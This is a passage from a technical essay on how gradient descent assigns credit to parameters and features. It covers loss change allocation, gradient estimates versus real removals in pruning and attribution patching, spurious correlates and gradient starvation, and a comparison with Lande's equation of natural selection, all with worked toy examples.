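How badly do these problems distort credit in real networks? Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, tried to divide the whole fall in the loss during training among the parameters. Their measure, Loss Change Allocation, gives each parameter this much of the change at every step:

credit = gradient for the parameter × distance the parameter moved

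A negative number means the parameter helped lower the loss. The researchers calculated this gradient on the entire training set, although training used small random batches of examples. They tested networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs.

When they used only the gradient at the start of each step, they overstated the total fall in the loss by 75 per cent at best and more than 4,200 per cent at worst. The errors all had the same sign because the loss tended to curve upwards in the direction the weights moved, as it does in the three-weight example. They then also calculated the gradient at the middle and end of each step and took a weighted average, adding more points where necessary. This brought the sum of the credits to within 0.3 per cent of the real change in the loss. In the three-weight example, the same procedure gives w₁ and w₂ exactly 0.25 each.

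With the corrected measure, only 50 to 58 per cent of the parameters that had any effect lowered the loss on an average step, and the rest raised it. No fixed group of parameters was consistently useful, since most helped about half the time. In one photograph classifier, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. Lan and colleagues say a parameter might move the wrong way because the batch is unrepresentative, because momentum is left over from earlier steps, or because the step is too large for the curvature. A parameter's gradient can therefore be correct for its batch even when the resulting movement raises the loss on the full training set.

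In the same classifier, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole. When the researchers froze the last layer at its random starting values, the network reached a lower training loss, even though the neighbouring layers then did less to reduce it. Freezing the first layer did not lower the loss, because the other layers' contribution to reducing it shrank by as much as the first layer had been raising it. A layer's measured contribution to the change in loss is therefore a poor guide to how the loss would have changed if that layer had not been trained.

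Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) later refined this accounting in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They allocated the change in loss on single examples to directions that combine many parameters. They chose directions in which the loss curves strongly, so they added a term for the curvature. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, they grouped examples by when the loss fell along each direction. The groups showed when the model learned to carry a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had not shown. A skill like this may not correspond to any single parameter, in which case allocating the loss change to parameters one at a time would not reveal it.

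In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) derived an exact version, which splits a model's output among parameters, training examples and steps by averaging gradients along the path of each update. For a small model trained on modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock), averaging over 10 points per update reproduced 75 per cent of the model's answers, and averaging over 100 reproduced all of them. To test the parameter scores, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring parameters in an image classifier and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. Across a wide range of sizes, the reduced network did about as well as one from a standard method that retrains the network as it removes weights.

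The same approach works on language models. In *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how a multilingual model learns to translate, the summed scores differed from the actual change in loss by less than 1 per cent on average. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, applied it to simulated updates of the Pythia models, whose developers published many intermediate versions. They wrote the influence of an update on the loss for a given text as a product:

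influence = − (sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the update points in the direction that would lower the loss on that text. A large update with an alignment of zero changes the model without changing its loss on that text. When the researchers trained the model on a text that it would memorise after many repetitions, the update had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that text, compared with about 0.18 for texts that it did not memorise. Updates from the rest of the data tended to raise the loss on the repeated texts, which may be why the model needed the repetition. Altering a small set of parameters with high influence removed the memorised texts from the final model, which is better evidence of causation than contributions that add up to the right total.

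A correct total doesn't guarantee a correct division. In the three-weight example, 0.375 and 0.125 add up to 0.5, and so do 0.25 and 0.25. The first division comes from moving w₁ before w₂, and the second from moving them together. The second is the natural choice for describing a training run, because training moves all the parameters together, but the total doesn't require it.

### Comparing gradients with real removals

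Engineers who want smaller networks need to know which parts they can remove. Testing each removal takes too long in a large network, so they estimate its effect from the gradient. Removing a weight w changes its value by −w, so the linear estimate of the change in loss is the gradient times −w. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) uses the square of this estimate to measure importance.

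One difficulty is that the average gradient is close to zero by the end of training, as it was for the three weights after their step. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) therefore drops the first-order term from its formula and keeps the curvature term. Molchanov and colleagues instead squared the estimates on each batch before averaging them, so that positive and negative gradients on different batches did not cancel.

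They compared their estimates with the measured effects of removing filters, groups of weights that each detect one pattern across an image. In three large image classifiers, the rank correlation between estimated and measured importance was above 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The size of the weights predicted importance much less accurately. This is good evidence that gradients can identify what a trained network relies on, at least when only one part is removed at a time.

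However, a small change in the set-up could make the estimates much less accurate. In a smaller network, the researchers applied an imaginary scaling factor to each filter and calculated the gradient for reducing it. For one group of layers, the correlation was 0.955 when the factor came after a normalisation step, which rescales the filter's output to a standard spread, but 0.275 when it came before. This is probably because normalisation cancels a slight reduction in a filter's output but cannot restore a filter that is off altogether, so reducing the output slightly has a quite different effect from removing the filter.

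The filters also showed redundancy, since the importance of those remaining changed as others were removed. The method worked best when the researchers removed a few filters at a time and recalculated. Removing 10,000 at once left the network with an error rate 0.68 percentage points higher than removing them in stages. *OrthoReg* (2020) criticises pruning methods for adding up the importance of filters as if they were independent, when filters in the same layer often carry much the same information.

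The closest recent test, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), studied a common way of finding out which components of a language model produce an answer. Researchers run the model on two slightly different inputs, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and measure how the probability of the correct next word changes. Repeating this intervention for every component is slow, so many researchers instead estimate the effect by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activity. The intervention changes activity rather than weights, but the estimate also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change.

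Zhang and Wang compared gradient estimates with real effects in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error of the gradient estimate ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread in real effects, depending on the model and the task. In one GPT-2 task, a component that responds to repeated words ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its gradient, which understated the effect more than fourfold. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. The component's own curvature was almost useless for predicting the error.

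Adding a term for the curvature of the whole network usually reduced the error. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one cut the error from 20 to 3.5 per cent. For a Pythia model on the same kind of task, the error was 22 per cent without correction. A single correction for the whole change overshot and raised it to 47 per cent, while five smaller corrections lowered it to 18 per cent.

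Gradient estimates can even get the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with the real effects of interventions in two models that control robots. In one, the estimated and real effects had a correlation of 0.946. In the other, when the researchers changed the direction named in an instruction, the estimated effect was large and positive, but the real effect was negative.

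Some researchers have responded by changing the estimate. *RelP* (2025) replaces the local gradients with other coefficients that follow real interventions more closely. Others have given up on gradients for this purpose. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) breaks a network's weights into simpler components and uses gradients to decide which components matter for each input, but it acknowledges that gradients become unreliable when units saturate. Its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), uses a definition based on removal. A set of components is unimportant for an input if removing any of them, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.

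Trying every combination is impossible, so the method was trained on random ones. The 2026 version, which was applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, searches for the combinations that do the most damage. This kind of test can handle the redundant pair u and v. It can class either as unimportant, but not both, because removing both would destroy the output.

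## Why features that merely correlate receive gradient

The size of a weight's gradient depends on a correlation in the data, so a feature can gain credit even if it has no bearing on the correct answer. According to Schaub, gradient descent raises the weights of features that correlate with the target and do not yet have enough weight. In a linear model, this follows from one line of calculus.

### A core feature and a correlate

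Suppose a network predicts how toxic a mushroom is from the shape of its gills, c, and the blueness of the cloth under it, s. Each measurement averages 0 over the training photographs and has a variance (here, the average of its square) of 1.

As in the network with three weights, the prediction is the sum of each measurement times its weight, and the loss is half the squared error, now averaged over all the photographs. This gives:

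gradient for the weight on s = −average of (remaining error × s)

The remaining error is the target minus the prediction. The gradient for the weight on c has the same form, with c in place of s. Neither formula depends on why the feature correlates with the error.

Now let c equal the target exactly, and let s have a correlation of 0.9 with it. When both weights are 0, the remaining error is the whole target, so the gradients are −1 for c and −0.9 for s. This means that s, the blue cloth, initially gets nine tenths as much credit as c, the gills.

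If training takes very small steps, so that time t is the sum of all the step sizes so far, the weights follow these curves:

weight on s = ½ (exp(−0.1t) − exp(−1.9t))

weight on c = 1 − ½ (exp(−0.1t) + exp(−1.9t))

Raising both weights together reduces error quickly, at a rate of 1 + 0.9, because the features nearly duplicate each other. Moving weight from s to c reduces error slowly, at a rate of 1 − 0.9, because only the photographs in which the features disagree contribute to the gradient in that direction.

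The weight on s peaks at about 0.40 when t = 1.64, when the weight on c is 0.55. By then the loss has fallen by 96 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.019. The gradient then pushes the weight on s down, but the weight takes about 7 units of time to halve and is still 0.18 at t = 10. Training eventually removes the weight on s, but an engineer who stops when the loss looks flat will have a network that still relies on the cloth.

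Classifiers can take far longer to stop relying on a correlate. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied linear classifiers trained with the exponential loss, which shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in correct answers. The core feature always matched the label, and the correlate usually did. They proved that, when the geometry of the data doesn't otherwise favour using the correlate, its influence relative to the core feature falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time.

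If a correlate matches the label 90 per cent of the time, for example, its weight rises to about 1.1 and stays there, while the core feature's weight keeps growing. The ratio of the correlate's weight to the core feature's is about 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Early in training, every example pushes on the weights about equally, so the correlate gains weight from the majority of examples, where it matches the label. By the time the exceptions could correct this, all the gradients are tiny.

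### Correlates that training keeps

In the linear example, the gills gave a perfect measurement of the target. Suppose instead that the photographs blur the gills, which adds random noise of variance 0.19 to c. The best weights are then 0.50 on c and 0.45 on s, and more training will not change them. The cloth helps because it provides a second noisy measurement of toxicity, with errors independent of those in the first. Using both gives a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.080 for the best network that uses only the gills.

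The balance between core and spurious features depends on which has the noisier relationship to the label. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a two-layer linear network in which the core feature determines the label up to random noise, and the label affects the spurious feature, also with noise. Roughly, ordinary training is guaranteed to learn features that work well enough without the spurious correlation only if the noise in the first relationship is smaller than the noise in the second.

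Even with perfect measurements, a penalty on large weights can leave some weight on the correlate. Suppose the engineer returns to the unblurred photographs but adds a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The best weights become 0.725 on c and 0.225 on s. Because the penalty squares each weight, splitting a given total between two weights incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one.

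Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out this effect for linear models with many inputs. To measure a model's reliance on the background, they calculated how much its output would still vary with the original label if the foreground were replaced with an unrelated one, such as a truck in place of a boat on blue water. Without a penalty, and with more examples than inputs, the reliance was zero on average. A small penalty increased it, while a very large one reduced it by shrinking all the outputs.

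They also proved that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest loss on new examples of the same kind lies in the range where a stronger penalty still increases the model's reliance on the background. An engineer who tunes the penalty on such examples will therefore end up with a model that relies partly on the background. That reliance improves predictions as long as boats keep appearing on blue water.

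Large networks can behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when they weren't. Bombari and Mondelli studied a network with a fixed random first layer and far more units than training examples. They proved that its predictions approach those of a linear model with a penalty, and that the size of this penalty depends on the shape of the units' response function. This may help explain why ordinary large networks keep spurious correlates even without an added penalty.

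Nagarajan and colleagues found another cause of the same result. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, long training by gradient descent with the exponential loss approaches the classifier that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. In image data, achieving that margin with the core features alone required larger weights as the number of examples grew. A classifier could therefore have smaller weights if it used the background for most pictures and fit the core features mainly to the few exceptions, even though the core features alone could have classified every picture.

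The share of examples that carry a correlate also affects how quickly a network learns it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed this using the tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on one input moves the network's output on another. When this kernel stays fixed during training, the error splits into components that each shrink at their own rate, like the rates 1.9 and 0.1 above. Components associated with large clusters of similar examples shrink faster. If most poisonous mushrooms lie on blue cloth, they form such a cluster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for the early stages of training.

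Lim and colleagues showed that the advantage of being learned first can survive full training. They considered the best linear fit to clusters whose centres point in unrelated directions. If every centre lies at distance 1 from the origin and examples vary around their cluster's centre with variance 1, a cluster holding 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one holding 5 per cent gets 0.05. If the examples in each cluster were identical, both weights would be 1. The rare cluster gets less weight because fitting it more closely would amplify the random variation in all the other examples.

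### Features that always coincide

If every poisonous mushroom lies on blue cloth and every edible one does not, s equals c throughout the training data. The gradients for the two weights are then identical at every step. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives a loss of zero, so all such pairs fit the data equally well. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each feature half the credit, as it did with the single photograph. If one weight starts out larger by chance, it stays larger by the same amount throughout training.

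When two features differ only in scale, the larger one gets more credit, regardless of relevance. Suppose the cloth fills much of the picture, so that s is three times c. The gradients at the start are −1 for c and −3 for s, and they stay in that ratio, so training ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Since s is also three times as large, the cloth supplies 0.9 of each prediction and the gills 0.1. Measuring the gills in different units would have changed the split.

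If a linear model can fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero on the squared-error loss ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that sum is 0.1, compared with 1 for using the gills alone. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that such a fit will use a redundant spurious feature if doing so reduces the sum. Deleting the feature also changes the remaining weights, so it isn't always an improvement. In one of the paper's examples, deleting it lowers the error for some groups and raises it for others.

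*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) extends the idea of scale to availability, its term for how easily a network can extract and use a feature. Networks sometimes rely on a more available feature over one that predicts the label better. The paper found that this bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and stronger still in deeper networks.

### Gradient starvation

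Learning one feature can also shrink the gradient for another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this gradient starvation and found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, each example's gradient is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. With two labels, that probability starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.01 once the network can use the cloth alone to give the right answer a probability of 0.99. The gradient for the gills from that photograph is then one-fiftieth of what it was, although the network may have learned nothing about gills.

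*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger in the data reduces the fully trained network's response to the second. For a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its parameters, the paper proves that this happens when two features of different strength occur together in the examples.

A chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow illustrates the problem. A network can reach zero loss on the book by learning to follow the arrows. Once it does, no error remains to drive further learning, even though the positions still contain the information needed to learn chess. On this account, learning the arrows does no harm as long as the network also learns chess.

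The exceptions determine how complete the starvation is. Suppose the cloth gives the right answer in 99 per cent of photographs, and the network has learned only the cloth. The weight on the cloth stops growing when the network's confidence also reaches 99 per cent, because the small upward pushes from the many ordinary photographs then balance the large downward pushes from the few exceptions. The gills give the right answer in both groups, so all the photographs push the weight on the gills upward. These pushes add up to about 0.02, compared with 0.5 at the start. With no exceptions, the confidence keeps rising and the gradient for the gills keeps falling towards zero.

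*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer nonlinear network in which both layers are trained. The label depended on whether two inputs were the same or different, so neither input predicted it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matched the label in most examples. The weights on all three could grow exponentially, but the shortcut had a much larger head start because it correlated with the label by itself.

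If exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions. This happens even when the network has enough training data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. Late in training, the shortcut exponentially suppresses the growth of the true rule.

When exceptions were more common in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the weights on the shortcut grew, overshot and shrank, and several units then began to learn the true rule. The network ended up with some units for the rule but kept others for the shortcut. In an idealised model of one unit, the rule's growth rate is about 0.40 when one example in ten is an exception, 0.09 when one in a hundred is, and 0.014 when one in a thousand is. The researchers have not yet proved that the full network behaves this way.

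*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had already reported much the same pattern in small networks trained on artificial rules of this kind. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the core rule perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it 99 per cent of the time. Simpler or more reliable shortcuts delayed this, and the networks retained the shortcut afterwards. So even when training recovers the core feature, it often doesn't remove the shortcut.

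*Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the network from becoming so confident in the arrows that no error is left for learning chess. In the simplified network, it also stops the learning of one feature from affecting the learning of another. But Lim and colleagues showed that a shortcut can still dominate a linear network trained with this penalty, because of the variation within clusters. Starvation is therefore only part of the reason shortcuts survive.

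### A real cause of lower loss

One way to test whether a correlate that gains weight in these ways deserves its credit is to remove s from the trained network, leave the other weight unchanged, and measure how the loss changes. Another is to compare the lowest loss any network could reach with and without s.

| Case | Weight on s | Rise in loss when s is taken out | Rise in the lowest possible loss without s |
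|---|---|---|---|
| Exact c, at t = 1.64 | 0.40 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Exact c, at t = 10 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Noisy c, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.032 |
| s always three times c, fully trained | 0.30 | 0.405 | 0 |

Removing s increases the loss in every case, so s helps this network on this data, which a free rider would not do. The correlate received its weight because it lowers the loss.

The zeros in the last column show that when the core feature c is exact or perfectly duplicated, a different network could have reached the same loss without s. But the gradient measures what would help the current network, which was not yet making full use of c when s gained its weight.

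Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separately define the ways a feature can be irrelevant. It may make no difference to a particular model's output, removing it may leave the lowest achievable loss unchanged, or changing it in the world may leave the outcome unchanged. In every row of the table, changing the cloth in the world would leave the outcome unchanged, but the cloth still affects the model's output because its weight is never zero.

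A spurious feature that lowers a model's error in training can raise it on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows that when the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, the model's squared error equals the error it would have if its output were averaged over the spurious feature, plus the variation in its output that the spurious feature causes.

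In a forest where the cloth's colour is random, the fully trained network with noisy gills has a loss of 0.250. The cloth accounts for 0.101 of this, exactly the amount by which it lowered the loss during training. The amounts match because, in a linear model, a weight at its best value lowers the training loss by half the weight's square times the variance of its input, and adds the same amount once that input becomes random noise.

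Nonlinear networks can also learn features that don't correlate with the label at all. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that networks with units that switch on and off learn such features together with the predictive ones, and then fail when the data change.

A feature could receive gradient even if it carries no information about the label on its own. Suppose a unit is on only for poisonous mushrooms, and a fallen leaf appears in half of all the photographs, poisonous or not. Strengthening the connection from the leaf to this unit raises the unit's output in half the poisonous photographs and leaves it off in all the edible ones. This lowers the loss because the combination of the leaf and the active unit correlates with the remaining error. The gradient for that weight is therefore correct, even though the leaf alone doesn't help predict toxicity.

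### Why the best possible fit may not be causal

A model can learn to use spurious correlates even with unlimited data, complete training and no penalties on weights. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example in which one variable affects the target and the target affects another.

Suppose a nutrient in the soil raises the amount of toxin in a mushroom, and the toxin changes the colour of a test strip. The toxin level equals the nutrient level plus random variation with variance 10, and the strip's reading equals the toxin level plus random variation with variance 1. With unlimited data and perfect training, a linear model that predicts the toxin level from both with the lowest squared error puts a weight of 0.09 on the nutrient and 0.91 on the strip. Dyeing the strip would not change the toxin, but the strip gets ten times the nutrient's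 weight because it predicts the toxin level more accurately.

If the variance of the nutrient and of the toxin around it doubles from 10 to 20, the best weights shift to 0.05 and 0.95. A model that used only the nutrient would have a weight of 1 in both places. Arjovsky and colleagues treat this stability as a sign of causation and point out that mixing and shuffling data from different places, as engineers usually do, removes the evidence of which relations are stable.

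A hidden common cause has a similar effect. A mushroom's species influences both its gills and its toxin, but trimming the gills with a knife would make it no safer to eat. Suppose that gill shape and toxin level each equal some inherited quantity of variance 1, plus independent random variation of variance 1. The best weight for predicting toxin from gills is then 0.5, while the effect of changing the gills is zero. (A learner that copies an expert's actions faces the same problem if the expert responds to something the learner can't see.)

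The gills are therefore not causally relevant to the label either, but they are a core feature that identifies poisonous mushrooms wherever the species keeps its shape. An engineer who wants a network that works in the forest wants it to use the gills. She does not need it to use only causes, and for many tasks a network limited to causes could not work.

*Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) gives the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image. In this sense the label causes the picture, so a network that reads digits infers a cause from its effects. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) argues that whether a task runs from cause to effect or from effect to cause influences how hard it is and which methods will help. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) argues that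 most machine-learning tasks run from effect to cause.

If the label causes every feature the network can observe, none of those features causes the label. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out, a predictor restricted to the label's causes would then have no inputs. It could use neither the shape of a 7 nor the colour of the ink, although only the colour is a bad guide to the digit.

It is more useful to learn relations that hold across settings, and the way training handles the data can help. In *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, Xu (2024) studied a problem in which part of the signal was the same in every environment and a spurious part varied. Gradient descent on the pooled data learned both parts. When training instead took large steps on one environment after another, the varying signal made the weights oscillate, and Xu proved that this could prevent them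 from learning the spurious part.

Sometimes, though, no single predictor is best everywhere. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) shows that this is usually the case when the label causes the features, because label frequencies can change even if the way labels produce features does not. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 is more likely to be a 7 in a town where most postcodes contain one, so the best network for that town will read it differently from the best network for a town where 7s are rarer.

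## The mathematics of natural selection and gradient descent compared

Natural selection does produce free riders, although the blue cloth isn't one. Biologists have an equation that predicts how fast free riders spread. It contains a gradient, so we can compare selection with gradient descent term by term.

### Lande's equation

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande published the equation in the 1970s:

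change in the average traits = G × β

β, the selection gradient, lists how much an organism's relative fitness (its number of offspring divided by the population's average) rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of variances and covariances. The variances measure how much organisms differ in each trait in ways that their offspring inherit, and the covariances measure how far two traits vary together.

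In a hypothetical population of animals, each heart pumps either strongly or weakly and beats either loudly or quietly. A strong heart scores +1 and a weak one −1, and a loud heart scores +1 and a quiet one −1. Half the hearts are strong and half are loud, but 90 per cent are either strong and loud or weak and quiet. Each trait then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

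Now suppose that every animal with a weak heart dies before breeding, loud or quiet, and that the survivors' offspring are exact copies of their parents. All the survivors have strong hearts, so the average for pumping rises from 0 to 1. Since 90 per cent of them also have loud hearts, the average for loudness rises from 0 to 0.8. Lande's equation gives the same answer. Strong hearts have a relative fitness of 2 and weak ones 0, a slope of 1 per unit of pumping. Among animals that pump equally well, loudness makes no difference, so β is (1, 0) and the response is:

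G × β = (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0.8)

Biologists call the change in loudness a correlated response. There was selection for pumping only, and loudness was a free rider.

If two parameters have direct effects of 1 and 0 on performance, a plain gradient descent step of size 1 moves the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

A free rider can even be harmful. Suppose selection is weaker, with a direct effect of 0.5 for pumping, and loudness has a direct effect of −0.25 because loud hearts attract predators. Average loudness still rises, by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.15, whereas gradient descent would have reduced it.

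Biologists can nonetheless find out which trait selection favoured. In 1983, Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to separate a trait's direct effect on fitness from its total association with fitness. They used multiple regression, which in effect compares animals that differ in loudness but pump equally well. In the example, loud hearts have an average relative fitness of 1.8 and quiet ones 0.2, which might suggest that loudness helps. When the regression includes pumping, the slope for loudness falls from 0.8 to 0.

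Peter and Rosemary Grant studied finches in the Galápagos during a severe drought in 1977. The selection gradients were 0.23 for body weight, 0.43 for bill depth and −0.17 for bill length, so among birds of the same weight and bill depth, those with shorter bills did better. But heavy birds with deep bills may also have long ones. If the traits are measured in standard deviations and bill length has a correlation of r with each of the other two, its total association with fitness is −0.17 + 0.66r. If r exceeds 0.26, this total is positive, and a biologist who measured only bill length would conclude that the drought favoured long bills.

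Regression can separate only the traits that somebody measured. If nobody had recorded how strongly the hearts pumped, loudness would have received the whole slope of 0.8. If strong hearts were always loud, the biologist would have no quiet, strong hearts to compare with the loud ones and would have to muffle some, as Sober suggested.

Natural selection has an equivalent of a gradient, which biologists can often estimate. Gradient descent changes each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the loss, whereas natural selection can also change a trait because it is inherited together with other traits that affect fitness.

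Inheritance can also prevent a useful change. Once all the weak hearts are gone, the population has no variation in pumping, and selection cannot improve pumping until mutation supplies new variation. Gradient descent works without existing variation because it can calculate the effect of a change that no network has yet undergone.

### How recombination weakens free riding

Sexual reproduction makes populations behave somewhat more like gradient descent, because the shuffling of genes, called recombination, breaks up accidental combinations. If pumping and loudness depend on genes on separate chromosomes, and mating is random, their covariance halves each generation. Without further selection, it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in three generations. Selection for pumping would then move loudness only an eighth as much as before.

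Genes close together on a chromosome separate more slowly. If recombination separates two of them in only 1 per cent of offspring, their covariance takes about 69 generations to halve. If a single gene makes the heart both strong and loud, recombination can't separate the effects at all. Recombination also doesn't reverse the rise in loudness that has already happened, because shuffling genes doesn't change how common each one is.

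Yeast is convenient for testing this because it can reproduce with or without sex. *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* (2012) explains that in asexual populations, a harmful mutation can spread along with a beneficial one if the genome as a whole has an advantage. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, describes an experiment in which significantly harmful mutations took over yeast populations that did not recombine. In populations that did, recombination separated harmful mutations from beneficial ones, and selection removed the harmful ones.

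In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011) tracked a gene variant that raises the mutation rate. Such a variant can spread by producing a beneficial mutation and being inherited along with it. It became more common in every asexual population of cells with two sets of chromosomes, and in some of these nearly every cell carried it within 150 generations. In the corresponding sexual populations, it declined towards extinction. The theory predicts this difference, but the variant also directly reduced fitness by enough to explain the decline by itself. It also declined in asexual populations of cells with one set of chromosomes. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the difference was due to recombination.

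Most free riders may do little harm individually. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (2024) discusses a study of asexual yeast in which about 80 per cent of the mutations that had spread in this way were neutral and about 3 per cent were significantly harmful. Only one of the 116 mutations tested lowered fitness by more than 1 per cent. But the paper estimates that most new mutations are slightly harmful, with effects too small for ordinary growth tests to detect. Together, many such mutations could do significant damage.

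*Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* (2017) found that, early in adaptation, sex helped mostly by bringing beneficial variants together in the same genome, so removing free riders may not be its main benefit. The paper suggests that clearing out harmful mutations might become more important later.

### Training rules that mix credit

Plain gradient descent has no need of recombination, because it never ties one parameter's movement to another's. But engineers seldom use plain gradient descent. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a formula that covers both natural selection and the more elaborate training rules:

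change = M × f + b + ξ

Here f is the direct push on each trait or parameter, M is the matrix that converts those pushes into change, b is systematic change from other sources, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix and f is the selection gradient, which together give Lande's equation. As the members of a population become more alike, the regression slopes in f approach the derivatives that gradient descent uses. In plain gradient descent, M has the step size on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

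Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, which splits the change in any average into a part due to changes in how common each variant is and a part due to changes in the variants themselves. He describes the formula as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it isn't evidence that evolution and training work alike. But it helps locate the sources of movement that a parameter's own gradient doesn't explain.

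| Term | In natural selection | In training | Can it move something with no direct effect on performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Selection gradient | Gradient | No |
| M | Heritable variances and covariances | Step size, or a matrix that rescales the gradient | Yes, if it has entries off the diagonal |
| b | Biased changes between parent and offspring | Momentum, weight decay | Yes |
| ξ | Genetic drift | Noise from small batches of data | Yes, but in no consistent direction |

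With momentum, gradient descent can keep crediting a parameter for an effect it no longer has on the loss. Suppose a training rule adds 0.9 of a parameter's previous change to its current one. If the parameter moves by 1 and its gradient then drops to zero, it still moves by 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a further total of 9. The parameter once affected the loss, but most of its movement comes after that effect has gone.

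Rumelhart and colleagues used weight decay, shrinking their weights by 0.2 per cent at each update. This works against free riders, because a weight that receives no gradient loses 18 per cent of its size in 100 updates.

Some optimisers (rules that turn gradients into parameter changes) let one parameter's gradient move another parameter. Newton's method does this by multiplying the whole gradient by a matrix that depends on how the loss curves. If that matrix had the same entries as G in the heart example, a gradient push of (1, 0) would move the parameters by (1, 0.8), as in the animals. RMSProp, a precursor of Adam, rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so a parameter with zero gradient doesn't move.

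However, the second parameter would not be a free rider. With that matrix and a quadratic loss, moving both parameters lowers the loss by 0.5, while moving only the first by 1 overshoots and raises it by 0.39. The second parameter has no effect at the starting point but becomes useful as soon as the first one moves, and Newton's method accounts for this. The matrix's off-diagonal entries describe how the parameters jointly affect the loss, whereas the covariance of 0.8 in the animals reflected only which traits they had inherited.

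Newton's matrix is too large to calculate for most modern networks. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) discusses several alternatives that take less computation. K-FAC, Shampoo and SOAP approximate a related matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters, alone and together, affect the network's predictions. If the approximation is poor, a parameter may move without helping to reduce the loss.

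Muon, another recent optimiser, treats the update to a layer's weights as a table. If the table is square, Muon aims for the nearest one whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose gradient descent would change four weights by 1 and 1 in the first row, and by 0 and 1 in the second. Muon would change them by about 0.89 and 0.45 in the first row, and by −0.45 and 0.89 in the second. The weight that had no gradient moves half as far as the weight beside it. Muon doesn't measure the curvature of the loss, so this calculation doesn't guarantee that the extra movement is useful.

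### Behaviours that move together

Even plain gradient descent, which leaves useless parameters alone, can change behaviour it was never training, because a network uses the same parameters for many different inputs.

Suppose a network scores photographs for toxicity by adding two measurements, each multiplied by its own weight. A photograph of a mushroom has the measurements (1, 0). A photograph of a pleated lampshade, whose folds look a little like gills, has (0.6, 0.8). An engineer trains the network only on the mushroom, and one step raises the mushroom's score by 0.1. The second weight has a gradient of zero, so the step raises only the first weight, by 0.1. This also raises the lampshade's score by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, although the lampshade never affected the loss.

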